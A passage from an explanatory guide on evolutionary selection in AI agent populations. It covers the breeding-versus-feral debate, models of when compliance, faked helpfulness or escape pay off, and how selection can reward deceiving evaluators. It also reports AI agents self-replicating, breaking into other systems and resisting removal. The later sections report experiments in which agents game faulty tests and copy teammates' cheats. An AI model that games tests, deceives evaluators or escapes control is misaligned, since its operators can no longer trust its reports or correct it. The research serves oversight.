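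Abilities that no longer affect reproduction can disappear. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking an unused ability, half the lineages lose it within about 69 generations. An ability may disappear faster if keeping it makes an agent worse at the selected task. Blount reports that Lenski's bacterial populations lost, to different degrees, the ability to use various foods that were absent from their flasks. *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli* (2006) found that the populations also became more vulnerable to repeated freezing and thawing.

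Populations can also come to depend on conditions that have never changed. Citrate helps *E. coli* take up iron even when the bacteria can't feed on it. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012) reports that three populations that could not feed on citrate had come to need it for their best growth on glucose. A population of language-model agents might similarly come to rely on a particular tool or document format. An operator can check for this by removing or changing one condition at a time.

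### Good and bad generations

When conditions vary, the average number of successors can be a poor guide to which strategy will spread. Suppose good and bad generations alternate. A risky strategy leaves 2 successors per agent in good generations and 0.4 in bad ones, an average of 1.2, while a steady strategy always leaves 1.1. Each starts with 100 agents, and there is room for all their successors.

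| Generations completed | Latest generation | Agents with risky strategy | Agents with steady strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | Good | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | Bad | 80 | 121 |
| 3 | Good | 160 | 133 |
| 4 | Bad | 64 | 146 |
| 5 | Good | 128 | 161 |
| 6 | Bad | 51 | 177 |

The risky strategy has the higher average but shrinks over time, because numbers of successors multiply from one generation to the next. Over one good and one bad generation, it multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, while the steady strategy multiplies by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The *geometric mean* gives the constant rate that would lead to the same long-run growth. For *n* generations with growth factors *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is

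(*w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The geometric mean growth factor per generation is √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for the risky strategy and 1.1 for the steady one. Even in a population of fixed size, the risky strategy's share falls from 50 to 22 per cent after six generations. An operator who stopped after the first or third generation would have picked the wrong strategy.

Rare disasters can have the same effect. Suppose a strategy leaves 1.2 successors per agent in 99 generations out of 100 but only 0.01 in the other. Its ordinary average is 1.19, but its geometric mean is 1.144, so a strategy that always leaves 1.15 outgrows it in the long run. However, if disasters occur at random, a run of 50 generations has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. In such a run, selection would favour the strategy that is worse in the long run. An operator who knows what kind of disaster to expect can add it to the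 tests instead of waiting for it to happen.

The geometric mean matters here because a bad generation affects every agent with the same strategy at once. Agents that share a language model or a tool face this kind of risk because they can all fail together. If each agent instead had its own independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the losses would be spread out, and in a large population the ordinary average would determine which strategy became more common.

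### A checklist for judging a claimed result

1. Do the current agents beat stored founders on the same tasks, with the same model and with cleared memories?
2. Do they also beat the last generation of a neutral control with similar turnover?
3. How many separate runs were there, and how many improved?
4. Does the claim concern only performance, or also the way agents achieve it?
5. Does the report give the number of strategies tried, including those in failed runs?
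6. Did the final tasks stay out of every decision about reproduction, stopping and which run to report?
7. Could agents have obtained the answers, or exploited an error shared by all the tests?
8. Do the agents still have the abilities they haven't recently needed?
9. Did the tests include bad conditions that would affect all the agents at once?

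## Controlling which agents reproduce

A breeder chooses which agents to copy and makes the copies. In open competition nobody chooses, and the agents that spread fastest become common, whether or not anyone wants them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that Darwin took the idea of natural selection from breeding, with nature in the breeder's place. For AI systems, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) calls selection by a breeder the "breeder" scenario and open competition the "ecosystem" scenario.

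Operators have a breeding programme if no new agents would appear without their intervention, and open competition if the population would carry on without it. An early example of open competition is Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites.

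In some populations, experimenters control only part of the selection process. Lenski's researchers decide what is in the flask and how much of each population to keep, but the bacteria copy themselves. Controlling reproduction also doesn't always produce the intended result. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, the experimenters controlled every birth and still ended up with agents that gave useless answers.

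### What an operator has to settle

Someone has to hold the permission to create agents. Agents that can rent servers or start other agents may take over this role without anyone having decided that they should. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking for this before deployment. Put as questions, their five points are:

- Can the system start new agents or copies of itself?
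- Do prompts, memories, tools or code last from one agent to the next?
- What changes them, for example rewriting, further training or merging?
- What makes some versions more common, such as test scores, sales, users' attention or avoiding removal?
- What can the agents reach, such as web browsers, cloud servers or robots?

A system with the first four properties meets Lewontin's conditions if its versions also differ in how well they spread. The fifth property determines how far those versions could spread. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to forbid agents from acquiring cloud servers or deploying themselves without supervision. They also want each version to carry a digital signature that the operator can revoke.

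Whoever sets the score used to select agents decides what the population becomes, even if someone else does the copying. If a company copies whichever agents keep users talking longest, the users' habits partly determine which agents reproduce. An operator should therefore write down who may change the score and prevent agents from editing it.

Records of descent should let the operator trace any running agent back to a founder. Rana and Singh would include system prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings in these records. If mutation is directed, the record also has to list what the model had read before it rewrote the prompt.

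To end a lineage, the operator has to switch off its current members, stop new copies, revoke its access to other systems, find every descendant, and delete the stored strategies and notes from which someone could restart it. In a breeding programme, this mostly requires good records. If agents can copy themselves, the operator also has to act quickly, because a lineage that triples each round shrinks only if the operator removes more than two-thirds of it per round.

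Partial removal also selects for agents that are hard to remove. Suppose a population starts with 1,000 ordinary agents and 10 resistant ones. In each round, both groups triple, and the operator then removes 80 per cent of the ordinary agents but only 60 per cent of the resistant ones. Ordinary agents decline by a factor of 0.6 per round, while resistant ones grow by a factor of 1.2. After eight rounds the total has fallen from 1,010 to about 60, which looks like success, but about 43 of the remaining agents are resistant and the population starts growing in the next round. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this danger to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems has to be complete.

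### Breeding or going feral

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces already exposes AI systems to natural selection. He reasoned that selection usually favours selfishness over altruism towards other species, so the most successful systems would probably deceive people and gain power at their expense. Boudry and Friederich disputed this in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), arguing that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders have produced docile animals, even though natural selection in the wild can produce selfish ones. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient, helpful AI systems, so current selection should favour those traits over selfishness. Boudry and Friederich grant that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

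*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, points out that many have established themselves there, even though domestication can make organisms less fit for life in the wild. The analogy with breeding therefore gives a reason to expect systems to be obedient while people keep breeding them, but it doesn't guarantee that they couldn't survive if people stopped.

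Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction but doubt that breeding keeps AI systems under control. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield or the size of maize plants, which have little effect on whether people can manage a cow or a field. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people or escape. Boudry answered with a commentary in the journal that published their paper, and their reply appeared in July 2026. Both sides want to stop people from releasing self-replicating agents, but they disagree about whether people still decide which AI systems get copied and whether breeding for ability weakens that control.

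### Whether copying is still a human decision

Anyone can download and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when users, hobbyists and competitors each pursue their own aims, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes also bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan. On this view, someone who breeds a model to spread scams is a malicious breeder, and the harm comes from human intentions.

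Boudry makes the same point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents. Human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the system as a step towards open competition.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites newer experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to make unauthorised copies. The reply acknowledges that these abilities did not evolve, but argues that they make open competition possible. There is also evidence from outside such experiments that agents can get past their operators' boundaries. Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a capability test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of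 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of this yet amounts to selection among self-copying agents. An agent that copies itself once shows that it can reproduce, but open competition also requires its copies to last, to differ in ways that they pass on, and to spread at different rates because of those differences. Investigators could look for this by tracing a sample of running agents back to the person or agent that started each one. Boudry's position would be hard to defend if unauthorised copies left, on average, more than one surviving copy each. If such copies were rare and soon died out, people would still control which agents reproduce.

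The tracing should also cover copies that people authorised. If an operator automatically approves whichever agent has the highest score, the approval doesn't affect which agents reproduce, and a change in what raises the score alters the population without any new human decision. Investigators could check how often operators reject a top-scoring agent, and why.

### Whether breeding for ability weakens control

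Boudry's main counterexample is chess computers, which programmers have selected for strength for decades. They now far outplay every human and are no harder to control, which shows that greater ability at a task doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But a chess computer can only choose moves, so becoming stronger gives it no new ways to avoid its operators. An agent that writes software and uses the internet may gain such ways as it improves.

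There is better evidence that selection against a trait can produce evasion, as it did when Ofria tested the copying speed of self-copying programs. But those programs were simple, and Ofria was trying to remove a useful trait. It is less clear what happens when developers reward ability without trying to suppress a useful trait.

Researchers could separate the two effects by breeding one population only for ability and a second for ability and obedience, alongside a neutral control from the same founders. In every generation, they would measure how often agents obeyed an order to stop, stayed within their permitted systems and reported their own errors. If obedience fell in the first population compared with the control, ability and controllability would be linked. The second population would show whether ordinary selection for obedience was enough to prevent the decline. The tests would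 have to include situations that agents could not easily recognise as tests.

Boudry also points out that successive commercial models have scored better on tests of good behaviour, and takes this as a sign that domestication is working. The trend is encouraging but inconclusive, because scores would also rise if models became better at recognising what a test rewards.

Even an obedient lineage may have a rare flaw. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders selected this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Agents, however, can be copied faster and in greater numbers than animals can be bred. To be 95 per cent confident that a strategy fails in fewer than one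 task in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the operator then makes 10,000 copies and each does ten tasks a day, a strategy that just meets this standard would fail ten times a day on average.

The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply the principle tend to ignore what is lost by doing without a technology, and blames it for avoidable deaths from burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and the objection is weaker against that ban than against restrictions on breeding programmes that are still under control.

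### When compliance pays

Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model to work out when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Helping takes resources an agent could otherwise use to reproduce, which reduces its offspring by a share *c*. A self-directed agent avoids this loss by working only for its own reproduction, but people reduce its offspring by a share π if they detect it. If people always detect self-directed agents and never punish helpful ones, helpful agents leave 1 − *c* offspring for every 1 − π that self-directed agents leave. Helping therefore spreads only if *c* is less than π.

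Imperfect detection reduces the average penalty for self-direction. Suppose compliance reduces an agent's offspring by 5 per cent, and detection reduces a self-directed agent's offspring by 20 per cent. If people detect a fraction *d* of cases, self-directed agents lose an average of 0.20*d* of their offspring, so compliance spreads only if *d* is above 0.05/0.20, or one quarter. If people detect 20 per cent of cases, self-directed agents lose only 4 per cent of their offspring on average, so they replace the compliant agents, which lose 5 per cent.

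A harsher penalty can backfire if people also punish helpful agents by mistake. Lo and Zhao add two further types of agent, neither of which is ever punished. One fakes helpfulness while remaining self-directed, and the other escapes human control over its reproduction. Both strategies reduce the number of offspring an agent leaves. In the following example, the reduction is 10 per cent for complying, 15 per cent for faking and 20 per cent for escaping. People misjudge 10 per cent of the agents that neither fake nor escape. The table gives each type's offspring as a percentage of what a self-directed agent would leave without penalties.

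| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 30% | 73.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 90% | 19.0 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

Compliant agents do best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below this range, self-directed agents do better. Above it, mistaken punishments harm compliant agents so much that faking is the better strategy.

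The formulas show why better evaluation is more useful than harsher punishment. With an error rate of ε, the smallest penalty that makes compliance better than open self-direction is

π_L = *c*/(1 − 2ε + *c*ε)

Let *k* be the cost of faking or escaping, whichever is cheaper. The largest penalty that still leaves compliance ahead of both is

π_U = (*k* − *c*)/(ε(1 − *c*))

If people halve their error rate to 5 per cent in the example, compliance does best under any penalty above 11 per cent, including a complete ban on reproduction. If the error rate exceeds about 27 per cent, no penalty makes compliance do best. Penalties also fail whenever faking takes less effort than complying, so an operator can also help by making tests take more effort to fool.

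### Helping people as insurance

Selection can favour helpful agents even without penalties. Agents in a lineage share a model and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. People may then prefer to restart agents that have been useful. Lo and Zhao treat helpfulness as insurance against such faults.

Suppose a common failure occurs in a given generation with probability *p*, and afterwards people restart only helpful agents. If a share *f* of the lineage is helpful, its offspring fall by a factor of 1 − *cf* in ordinary generations, and its numbers fall in proportion to *f* after a failure. Since growth multiplies over generations, the best share is the one that maximises the average logarithm of growth,

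(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*) + *p* ln *f*

A lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its agents that help is *f* = *p*/*c*, as long as this is no more than 1. If failures occur in 5 per cent of generations and helping reduces an agent's reproduction by 10 per cent, the best fraction is half. A lineage with no helpful agents grows faster in generations without a failure but dies out at the first one.

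This insurance loses its value if people restart the wrong agents or if lineages become able to restart themselves. In the same example, if people judge agents correctly 90 per cent of the time, the best share of helpful agents falls from 50 to 38 per cent. Below an accuracy of about 74 per cent, selection favours no helpfulness. Even if people judge perfectly, helpfulness disappears once a lineage's own capacity for recovery exceeds about 53 per cent of what people provide.

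People may also stop making the effort to tell helpful agents from others, because everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they took part in choosing it. Good behaviour established by penalties can disappear once the penalties end. If helping reduces an agent's number of offspring by 5 per cent and people no longer favour helpful agents, the ratio of helpful to self-directed agents falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 50 generations (0.95⁵⁰).

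Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because quantities such as the risk of common failures and the accuracy of people's judgements are hard to estimate. The model also assumes that agents inherit their tendency to help, so it leaves out agents that change their behaviour when conditions change. Its most useful implication for someone running a breeding programme is that an incentive has to stay in place for as long as the population reproduces.

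### Agents that design their successors

In ordinary breeding, the operator chooses parents but has little influence on which mutations occur. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which each AI system designs its own successors, which may have almost nothing in common with it. People decide only how much computing power each design gets, and therefore how many successors it can have. Harris represents the possible designs as a branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

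Fitness need not increase in this model, because a successful system may design poor successors. Long-run success depends on how well a whole line of descendants does. Suppose one design leaves ten successors, and each descendant after that leaves only one. Another design leaves two, and so do all its descendants. The first lineage has ten members in every generation, while the second has 16 after four generations and keeps doubling. An operator who judged them by the first generation would choose the lineage that does worse in the long run.

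Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level any descendant can reach, provided that fitness has an upper limit and every system has some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one whose line of descendants stays the same. Locking preserves good designs, much as exact copying does in ordinary selection.

This result is desirable only if fitness measures what people want. Suppose an evaluator's rating is the sum of an agent's ability and the extra credit it gains by deceiving the evaluator. An honest agent with an ability of 80 is rated 80, while a deceptive agent with an ability of 75 that gains 15 points by deception is rated 90. If the number of copies is proportional to the rating, the deceptive agent leaves 12.5 per cent more successors. A descendant with an ability of 80 that also gained 15 points by deception would be rated 95, so selection increases both ability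 and deception.

Boudry argues that a language model only appears to deceive, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. That may be true of a deployed chatbot, but not of agents whose ratings determine how many copies people make. Successful deception can become more common among these agents even if they don't want to be copied.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This removes the reward for charming or misleading a person, but objective tests can also have loopholes, as with GenProg's empty lists. Harris also shows that reaching the highest fitness doesn't rule out catastrophe if the harm a design can do is unlimited. Harris's theory leaves out communication between systems, so it can't represent agents that pick up behaviour from one another.

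### Cheating learned from teammates

A behaviour can spread among agents that are already running, even when someone controls which agents reproduce. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to write code for particular test inputs or tamper with the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer just for that test.

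Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 per cent of the team members cheated. A further experiment traced this cheating to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed those tests. Of the single agents given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file but not the sentence.

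In later rounds, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights and instructions stayed the same throughout, so cheating spread quickly without any change in which agents reproduced. An operator who looked only at records of descent would have found nothing unusual.

The effect depended on the model. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5, so one such result doesn't show that a model is safe in every team.

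Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Agents probably copy the cheat both because its acceptance suggests that the team tolerates cheating and because the code shows how to pass a test that honest solutions always fail. When Vaid removed only the labels, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels, so the method alone was enough for most of them.

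Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether a single cheat could spread through a large organisation. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while the others cheated 2 per cent of the time. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

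Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if it was labelled as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends giving warnings before acceptance, and accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

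The experiments may overstate how readily agents learn to cheat in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. Seeing honest teammates fail also increased cheating, from 0 to 14 per cent in one experiment, even when no cheat was visible. Still, faulty tests are common enough in software that an operator can't assume agents will never face one.

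A breeder can make this problem worse by choosing parents from agents that passed the visible tests. Short lifetimes can help contain the habit of cheating, provided newcomers start from stored prompts and don't inherit the old team's record. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over the new problem with only its predecessor's notes, 39 per cent cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it hadn't.
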